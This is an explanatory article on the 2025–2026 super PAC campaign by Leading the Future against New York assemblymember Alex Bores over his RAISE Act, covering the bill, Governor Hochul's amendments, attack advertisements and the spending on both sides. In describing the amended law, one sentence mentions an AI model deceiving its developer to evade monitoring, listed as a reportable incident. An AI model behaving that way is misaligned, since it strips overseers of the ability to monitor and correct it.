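# Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's RAISE Act

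## The RAISE Act, Alex Bores and the founding of Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of US political committees that technology investors and executives launched in August 2025. It supports candidates who favour light, national rules for artificial intelligence and opposes those who do not. In November 2025 it named Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. Bores had sponsored a state AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network then spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI regulation spent millions of dollars supporting him, but he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by about four points in June 2026.

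### Bores and his bill

Bores has a bachelor's degree from Cornell and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech, where he specialised in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government clients. He says he left over its work for US immigration enforcement, an account disputed in the campaign. After jobs at two smaller technology companies, he won an Assembly seat on Manhattan's Upper East Side and took office in January 2023. In October 2025 he entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat.

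Bores wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. By then, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, the bill had lost two provisions, one requiring third-party audits and one protecting whistleblowers. Bores's office argued that existing labour law covered most of what the whistleblower provision did.

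The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text as passed, imposed duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on the computing power for such training. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also included models made by distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The bill exempted universities doing academic research.

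The RAISE Act's central concept was "critical harm," which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially helped cause. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions and tests, publish a redacted copy, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the failure of a critical control, even if nobody had been hurt,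 provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

Most of these requirements were paperwork, and the large developers already met some of them voluntarily. One sentence went further, barring a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would have had to. The attorney general could seek an injunction, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue.

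### What Governor Hochul changed

The bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul's desk until December. She signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios noted in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Formally, she signed the June text, with a deal that the legislature would replace it. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

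Her opening offer had been a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, the weaker law that California had enacted earlier in 2025. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate, after which legislators bargained some of their own provisions back in. The replacement text from the New York State Legislature repeals the June article outright and starts again:

| Provision | June 2025 text | Replacement text |
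|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
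| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Detailed published framework, which the company must follow |
| Release of dangerous models | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar; the framework must describe how the company reviews risks when deciding to deploy |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the attorney general and homeland security division | 72 hours, to a new state office; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
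| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The loss of the release limit matters most. Under the replacement, the state can punish a company for hiding a danger or breaking its own published plan, but the act has no general rule against releasing a dangerous model. Replacing the computing-cost test with a revenue test also exempts some companies from the heavier duties. As Route Fifty pointed out, AI developers can raise billions from investors while earning very little, and the sponsors' test would have reached Chinese companies with lower revenues. Developers below the revenue line must still publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, though the clause on the attorney general's penalties mentions only large developers.

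The replacement text also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, though this drew less notice. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

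The sponsors did win some provisions. New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The sponsors' joint statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), also lists a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which will be funded by developers' fees and can write further rules. Large developers must send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", which is a fair claim when compared with California's law, but it was much weaker than the June bill. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, judged the core transparency requirements "largely intact", but those were always the milder half of the bill.

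Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its target before any of this happened. In November 2025, the bill awaiting a decision was still the June version, which included the release limit and the $30 million penalty.

### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, calls it an independent-expenditure-only committee. An independent expenditure is money spent, without coordinating with any campaign, on a message urging voters to elect or defeat a particular candidate. Super PACs grew out of two court cases, *Citizens United*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2010, and *SpeechNow*.

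A super PAC can spend freely, but it may not give money to a candidate or a party. According to Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC*, it also may not coordinate its activities with them. It must report its donors to the FEC, although the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the reports do not always show where the money originally came from.

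Advocacy nonprofits work under looser rules than super PACs. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, they can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and criticise his record without disclosing their donors, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote against" or "defeat". Leading the Future has two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic primaries and American Mission for Republican ones, and a nonprofit, Build American AI.

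### The network and its money

Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. The launch announcement, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (printed by Georgia CEO, 2025), listed as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, took part in talks before the launch. The network planned to work first in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

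Leading the Future based its case on competition with China and the burden of many different state laws. Moffatt and Vlasto accused their opponents of wanting to "erect a patchwork of regulation" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). The concern is real, because a developer sells the same model in every state. It would have to satisfy every state's rules, and so would tend to follow the strictest.

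The network's proposed remedy, a single national framework, was more contentious. In practice it meant preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had no framework ready, and the launch announcement did not describe one. Earlier in 2025 the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, but the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. Critics could reasonably suspect that Congress would override state laws well before it passed any national rules. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also fits the June version of the RAISE Act better than the final one, which borrows the revenue test and much of the language from California's law.

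The network's leaders cite much larger totals than appear in federal filings. At launch it announced more than $100 million in commitments. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its year-end FEC filing, shows that the super PAC had received $50.3 million by 31 December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in August, recorded as half each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September. Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had therefore supplied over 99 per cent of the super PAC's money.

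The committee told NOTUS that the whole network, nonprofits included, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the federal filings. Some of the roughly $74 million difference may have gone to Build American AI or to state committees, and some may have been pledges that the network counted as raised, but public filings are not enough to explain the gap. Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that by April 2026 the network put its total above $140 million. The super PAC accounted for about $75 million of that, including another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

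Spending on candidates was far lower: roughly $35 million by late October 2026, across all races.

### The Fairshake precedent

Leading the Future took its plan from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, that industry's super PAC, had Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors and Vlasto as its spokesman. The industry's super PACs spent over $130 million in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. They backed friendly candidates in both parties and targeted a few prominent critics.

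Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, was the first. Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements that called her a fake, an actor and a hypocrite, according to The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary*. She finished a distant third, and Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of cryptocurrency, had "ended her career in Congress". In Ohio an affiliate, Defend American Jobs, spent $40.13 million to help Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, as Semafor reported in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

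Hardly any of this advertising concerned cryptocurrency. The Washington Times (2024) found that none of the pro-Moreno advertisements mentioned it, and BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) says they focused on his family and his Trump-aligned views on energy. The method depends on both voters, who are shown whatever is most likely to persuade them, and other politicians, who see who paid and why.

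It is hard to say how much the money affected the results, because Porter was well behind and Brown was defending a seat in a state that Trump carried easily. But even without proof that it was decisive, the spending could deter politicians who didn't want to risk becoming targets. Congress later passed landmark cryptocurrency legislation with votes from Democratic senators whom the industry had helped to elect.

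The bipartisan approach alienated at least one donor. Ron Conway, who had given to Fairshake, was furious that it backed Moreno. "How short sighted and stupid can you possibly be," he wrote to industry executives, and he said he would stop giving. By the end of 2025 he had given $500,000 to Think Big.

Whether the method would work for AI was uncertain from the start. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First, a rival network that backs candidates who favour regulation. He told NOTUS that AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but polling supported his claim. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans favoured AI safety even if it meant slower development.

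## The announcement, the advertisements and Bores's response

### The November announcement

On 17 November 2025, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto announced that Leading the Future would oppose Bores. Their statement, quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. They called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership, leave users open to foreign manipulation and undermine national security. They wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework" instead.

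The network also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who played political games with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled being told in a call the day before the announcement that the super PAC had pledged to spend "millions" against him. He wrote that the network raised this to at least $10 million three weeks later, but did not say where it gave that figure. At about that time the network was describing a seven-figure campaign covering his race and one in Texas, with more to come, according to Gold's (2025) CNN report, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The two figures are compatible if the seven-figure campaign was only the opening phase. The network eventually spent less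 than $10 million against him.

Bores has also said repeatedly that the network's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. In his June essay, he claims that they said so publicly. The same claim appears in a campaign text reproduced in *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bores also made it in April on The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, used similar words but blamed OpenAI for the threat, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

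None of these accounts gives a speaker, date or place for the phrase "make an example", and the published extracts of the November statement do not contain it. Bores then told Klein that the network wanted to beat him so badly that other politicians would run from AI regulation. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) has a closely matching line, but as the reporter's own description of the tactic. Without an original source, "make an example" is safer to treat as Bores's summary of the network's motive than as a quotation, although the promise to oppose candidates "across the country" is close to it in substance.

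Bores admitted that the announcement rattled him at first, but he used it the same day. He told CNBC that he had a master's in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade in technology, and that if his opponents feared regulation by people who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves". Common Dreams reported that he then asked on X for donations from anyone who did not want "Trump megadonors writing all tech policy". He also thanked the PAC for "their partnership in raising up the issue", in a remark to WIRED that City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quotes. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, applauded him in a press release for becoming the first target.

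Bores had good reason to welcome the publicity. More than half a dozen other candidates were running, among them Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a well-known critic of President Trump. Being the AI industry's chosen opponent set Bores apart from them. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who had worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that the attention raised Bores's profile, but said it would still be a net negative if the network spent $2 million on advertising against him and he lost.

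### The first advertisement

Think Big, the network's affiliate for Democratic primaries, released its first advertisement against Bores in the second week of December. The 42-second advertisement cost nearly $120,000 to air. Governor Hochul had not yet acted on the RAISE Act, and there were rumours that she would weaken it, so the advertisement could pressure her as well as Bores.

The ad showed Bores's face superimposed on the state capitol, over ominous music. Its narrator warned that the bill would produce "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", hold back new technology and put New Yorkers out of work, without protecting anyone. Nobody could check these predictions at the time, but the one about jobs was hard to believe because the bill applied only to the largest developers.

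The second half of the advertisement concerned Bores's supporters. It showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul, co-hosted by Bores and attended by "proponents of effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide where charity does the most good, and some of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Next came a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who was a major funder of the movement before he was convicted of fraud. The picture showed him in an orange jumpsuit, a detail for which Vlasto took credit. The advertisement asked whether these two men should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

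Bores did have substantial support from people worried about AI. In the last quarter of 2025 he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism, and another $364,000 from employees of major AI laboratories. Together that was over a third of the $2.2 million his campaign raised in 2025, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. The connection with Bankman-Fried was guilt by association. He had funded effective altruism, and some people from that movement had attended an event that Bores co-hosted for someone else.

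Vlasto said he wanted to present Bores as an "outlier", part of a "'doomer' ecosystem" too fearful of AI to belong among reasonable people who favoured some caution. Bores replied that many people in the industry wanted "reasonable regulations", and that this was why its employees donated to him.

On the same day, the network released an advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for Congress in Texas on a promise of "ensuring America's AI dominance". It spent more than $700,000 on the advertisement, about six times the cost of the first attack on Bores. The Gober advertisement did not mention AI.

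### The Palantir advertisements

In late January 2026 Think Big shifted its advertising to immigration. A 30-second advertisement claimed that Bores had earned a six-figure sum from "building and selling the tech for ICE", that he had helped ICE deport people, and that "ICE is powered by Bores's tech". ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, and Palantir was one of its contractors.

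Think Big initially reported spending $326,000 on television and digital versions of the advertisement. Within a few weeks, Axios put the cost at $1 million. At the start of February the network added a social media spot about Palantir employees donating to Bores. Palantir employees were donating to him, but the sums were small. Bores had said in October that they gave $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on his first day, a little over 1 per cent, not counting former employees.

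Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter the weekend after the January advertisement appeared, and also wrote to the television stations. In the letter, the campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" and denied that Bores had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE". It also accused Think Big of buying the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to withdraw the advertisement before Monday. Campaign consultants told City & State that such letters are fairly common, though campaigns do not send one for every negative advertisement. Think Big continued its attacks after receiving the letter. In April Klein was still describing "endless attacks" on Bores in the district, and he opened his programme with a clip of the ICE claims.

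Vlasto answered the letter by accusing Bores of hypocrisy. He demanded that Bores disclose what products he had worked on, whether Palantir had used them in its relationship with ICE, and how much the company had paid him. Think Big's advertisement had already given voters answers to these questions, but Vlasto's statement offered no evidence that Bores had built software for ICE.

The attack was also awkward because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's original backers. Klein called this "a pretty strong level of political shamelessness". Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. That fits the year-end filing of Leading the Future's main super PAC, which does not list Lonsdale as a donor, so Klein went too far in naming him among the largest donors. But the two affiliates are part of one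 network with the same leaders, so the distinction did little to answer the charge.

### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, by then one of a few people leading its work with the federal government. City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) found that the company worked for ICE before he arrived and throughout his time there. He says he never worked on the ICE contract. His projects were for civilian agencies, including the Department of Justice, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

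His most specific evidence concerns Palantir's contract with the Justice Department, which limited the work to three types of case that both sides had to agree on. Bores told Klein that after Trump took office in 2017, the department's new leaders proposed the opioid epidemic, violent crime and civil immigration. He said he accepted the opioid work, accepted the violent crime work on condition that it was not "a dog whistle", and refused the immigration work. His campaign gives a similar answer about a 2018 patent that bears his name, for a database system. It says Palantir used the software to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department and never used it for ICE.

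No published evidence contradicts him on these points, and some of his former colleagues support him. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) cites Fast Company's interviews with two current and three former Palantir employees, who saw the advertisements as opportunistic. Some of them also thought the advertisements misrepresented Bores's record. The claim that he built ICE's technology therefore looks false. The advertisements could accurately have made the milder charge that Bores spent more than four years at a company that supplied ICE, rose to a senior role selling to the government, and stayed for about two years after the ICE work became controversial.

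His reasons for leaving are harder to verify. ICE has two main branches. Homeland Security Investigations deals with crimes such as trafficking, while Enforcement and Removal Operations carries out deportations. Early in Trump's first term, Palantir said it would work only with the investigations branch, but in 2017 the Intercept reported that the deportation branch was also using its software. Bores says he and others wanted the contract to forbid such use, and that executives made clear they would renew it without that condition. "So I made plans to quit," he told Klein.

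In 2022 he had said more simply that he quit "when they made the decision to renew". Palantir's contract was renewed in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal. The dates are consistent if the company had privately decided to renew before March. Bores left for a job already lined up at Merlon.ai, which sold anti-money-laundering software to banks. Cass said he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He gave City & State no details of his internal objections beyond conversations with colleagues.

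On 13 February 2026, Bloomberg Law published a more damaging account, *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim*. According to Klein's summary, the story alleged that Palantir's human resources department had warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker shortly before he left. It also alleged that he had blamed burnout and too much travel in his exit interview.

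Bores denied that anyone had accused him of sexual harassment or that the company had disciplined him. He said that he had retold a story from work, about a client's marketing presentation on how people use tissues, that someone disliked it, and that human resources spoke to him once and dropped the matter. He said he had never seen the notes from his exit interview, and that the Bloomberg reporter told him she did not have them either and was relying on what executives had said. He blamed Palantir executives who resented his criticism of the company, and said Palantir had tried to rehire him a year later.

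The two explanations for his departure could both be true. Someone who was tired of travelling and also objected to a contract might well mention only the travelling in an exit interview. The Fast Company interviews are mainly relevant to the advertisements. The evidence about his motives in 2019 consists of his own account, the colleagues who he says heard him object, and an unpublished document that his critics describe differently.

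### Why the subject changed

Bores had expected attacks on a subject other than AI. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said in an interview before the attacks began, "because they're in the wrong." He pointed to polls showing wide support for AI safety rules. The first advertisement did attack him on AI, but the ICE advertisement, which had much more money behind it, did not.

Vlasto did not claim that ICE was related to the network's aims. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he told the reporter of *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. He added that the network would run whatever campaign was "most effective". Immigration raids, and killings by federal agents in Minneapolis, were dominating the news at the time. Bores and most of his rivals were calling for the abolition of ICE, so an apparent contradiction in his past was an obvious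 target.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, thought the order of the advertisements mattered because politicians would learn from the first what would get them into trouble with Leading the Future, and from the second how bad the trouble would be. There is no direct evidence that the network planned it that way. Vlasto's explanation is enough to account for the choice of topic, and Fairshake had worked the same way in 2024.

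The network still campaigned on AI, however. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* says the network's attack advertisements avoided AI safety, which is wrong about December and seems inconsistent with the campaign text quoted in the same post. In that text, the Bores campaign complains about glossy mailers using words such as "doomer" and "effective accelerationism", the name of a movement that wants faster technological progress, and about the PAC having spent millions accusing Bores of secretly working for the AI industry. The campaign was mocking its opponents, so its description may be exaggerated, but Vlasto was publicly making much the same accusation against Bores.

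He targeted Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, which had given $20 million to the pro-regulation network Public First. In June he said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Other candidates also raised the AI companies' involvement. Schlossberg told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

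Groups partly funded by Anthropic were spending heavily for Bores. But he had drafted the RAISE Act and got it through the legislature months before Public First existed, so the money cannot explain why he wrote it. Bores told the Associated Press that the contest was "one ideology versus another", not one company against another.

### Bores's plan and his June essay

While the Palantir advertisements were running, Bores published a plan for AI legislation in Congress. By Axios' account, the February 2026 plan covered much more than the catastrophic risks in the RAISE Act:

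- Children would need parental consent to use AI tools, with checks on users' ages, and chatbots would have to meet safety requirements.
- A national privacy law would give people rights over their data, with penalties for malicious deepfakes.
- Technology companies would pay for the upgrades to the electricity grid that data centres need, so that residents' bills did not rise.
- Companies would report how AI was changing their workforce, and a tax on large AI companies would fund an "AI dividend".
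- Powerful models would undergo independent safety testing, and developers would have to report cybersecurity incidents.

The last item partly revived the third-party audits that Bores had given up in Albany. The other items tied AI to children, jobs and household bills, which more voters were likely to care about than biological weapons. Bores presented the plan as a middle course between people on the right who "just want to let it rip" and people on the left who wanted to "put the genie back in the bottle".

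Bores was less careful when describing his opponents. He told NOTUS that one side was saying "No one should regulate this at all", which was not Leading the Future's stated position. In the same interview he likened the network's $100 million to a venture capital investment, small compared with the trillions its backers might earn if nobody restrained them.

By June, Bores was treating the attacks as a qualification for office. In an essay in The Nation a week before the primary, he recalled Franklin Roosevelt welcoming the hatred of the rich in 1936 and wrote, "Leading the Future's spending is, in its way, a credential." He argued that if he won, other politicians would learn that they could survive such an attack, and that if he lost, a "chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. This was a good way to motivate donors and volunteers, but it also encouraged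 other politicians to treat his defeat as a warning if he lost.

### The network's case against him

Leading the Future came to support the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul negotiated. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto cited that support as proof that the network did not oppose state laws. CNBC reported that the network had opposed Bores largely because he pushed for a more aggressive version.

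This position is more coherent than it first appears. The final law lacked the June 2025 bill's limit on releasing dangerous models. Anyone who thought that limit harmful had reason to keep Bores, its author, out of Congress, especially if Congress was about to write the national rules. His call for independent testing showed that he had not moved towards the network's view since then.

Other facts fit the policy explanation less well. In November Moffatt and Vlasto had objected to a patchwork of state laws, and the amended RAISE Act is still a state law, though it is close to California's. Micah Lasher, Bores's main rival, had co-sponsored the bill, yet CNBC lists only Bores as a candidate the network opposed through the end of June. Bores was the bill's lead author and had made AI central to his campaign, which partly explains the difference in treatment and also made him useful as a warning.

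Critics thought the campaign was mainly intended as a warning. Billen said Leading the Future wanted to "scare other legislators into submission" and that its goal was "not actually to kill Alex's race". Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in an informal group of about 20 state lawmakers working on technology, said they were watching the race and were "all pretty nervous". She said the pressure had made them more willing to help one another.

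The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described its purpose as backing leaders who would establish "a clear, consistent national framework" and beat China. That may well have been the long-term goal, but it does not explain why the network named Bores seven months before the primary, which gave him free publicity and a fundraising pitch. The early announcement makes more sense if the network wanted to get the attention of other politicians, or its own donors, as well as keep him out of Congress.

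## Spending on both sides and the June 2026 primary

### The groups that came to Bores's aid

Leading the Future's attack on Bores drew in groups that supported him and together spent more than twice as much as it did. The largest was Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's affiliate for Democratic races. It started with $450,000 in mid-February 2026, and by then Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

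The same month, Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation, according to NPR's report on WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs Public First, disputed that Anthropic controlled it. He told the Associated Press, in a report Newsday carried, that he had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

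Public First Action then gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The PAC's filings list the nonprofit as the donor, so they do not show how much of Anthropic's $20 million, if any, paid for advertisements about Bores. The network's bipartisan super PAC, also called Public First, raised about $3.4 million that quarter and gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Much of the money it raised came from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

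Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, joined in around the start of May through his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, and was its only donor. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) reported that another group, DREAM NYC, had by June received most of its disclosed money, nearly $300,000, from a single Anthropic employee. DREAM NYC ran an advertisement about who was funding Think Big.

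Guardrails Alliance had different backers. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and several progressive groups, along with current and former technology workers. The group registered in May, said it had raised $5 million, and bought its first advertisements on 18 June, five days before the vote. Its spending in the race was small, but it complicates the claim that Bores's outside support came only from Anthropic.

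AI company employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000. It also listed 21 contributions, worth $57,500, from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores. Google employees had given $73,800, Microsoft employees $23,000 and Meta employees $16,250. These amounts add up to $356,550, slightly less than the $364,000 that Axios had counted for the last quarter of 2025 alone, so the two counts probably use different definitions of AI companies or employees.

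City & State (2026) found in February that almost half of the money Bores had raised came from California. Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, supplied 17 per cent of the total, slightly more than Manhattan's 16 per cent.

### What each group spent

| Group | Main donors | Position | Spending in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | About $8.2 million |
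| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action, Public First | For Bores | About $13.1 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | About $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | Individuals, including an Anthropic employee | For Bores | About $1.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions, progressive groups, technology workers | For Bores | About $0.3 million |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | About $10 million |
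| Nuestro PAC | Somos PAC, Committee for Hispanic Causes PAC | Against Lasher | Over $3 million by 19 June |

News reports gave different totals for the race, mostly because they counted different groups. Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC together spent about $21.3 million. Adding DREAM NYC, which had an Anthropic donor, gives the $23 million that WYSU attributes to groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The four groups supporting Bores spent about $18.5 million, which most outlets rounded to $19 million. Adding Think Big's $8.2 million gives the $27 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). That title is imprecise, since Larsen's money was his own and OpenAI denies that the super PAC speaks for it.

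Two other totals probably include spending by Nuestro PAC, which says it represents Latino interests and which attacked Lasher. On primary day, Leading the Future complained of "$21 million across 5 dark-money super PACs" supporting Bores, in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The four groups in the table and Nuestro PAC make five, and together they spent a little over $21 million. Including Nuestro PAC would also explain why WYSU gives a second total, of more than $29 million, for AI and technology groups. But Nuestro PAC's link to AI is uncertain. One of its donors, Somos PAC, had recently received a large gift from the fund of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and City & State wrote that this might make Nuestro PAC part of the AI fight.

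"Dark money" is also a poor description of some of these groups. Larsen's super PAC had one donor, whose identity was public. The label fits Jobs and Democracy PAC better because most of its money came through a nonprofit.

Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, puts its spending in the race at $6.47 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed the same day, shows $3.90 million. So for most of the campaign, Leading the Future was outspending Jobs and Democracy PAC, its main rival, and about $9 million of that PAC's support came in the last two weeks. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of technology companies' political spending, lists television, digital and newspaper advertisements from those days, and a billboard on a truck.

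Some of those entries repeat, including a $294,142 digital purchase that appears six times between 15 and 17 June, so a tally could have counted the same purchase more than once. But the PAC's finances suggest that the $13.1 million is about right. The PAC received roughly $13 million from the two Public First groups in the second quarter and had $1.3 million left at the end of June. It had also spent a smaller amount supporting Bores earlier in the year.

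Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, put $10 million into Stand for New York to help Lasher, who had once worked for him. Overall, outside groups spent more to help Bores than to defeat him. They spent about $21.5 million promoting Bores or attacking Lasher, and about $18 million promoting Lasher or attacking Bores. The candidates' own campaigns had raised far less by 3 June, with $3.7 million for Bores and $2.6 million for Lasher.

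### The complaint about Think Big's payments

On 5 May Campaign Legal Center, a group that presses for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, American Mission. The complaint was about the companies they paid, not their donors. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), Think Big had made 96.8 per cent of its payments, about $6.5 million across all its races, to one company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid almost all its money to another, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

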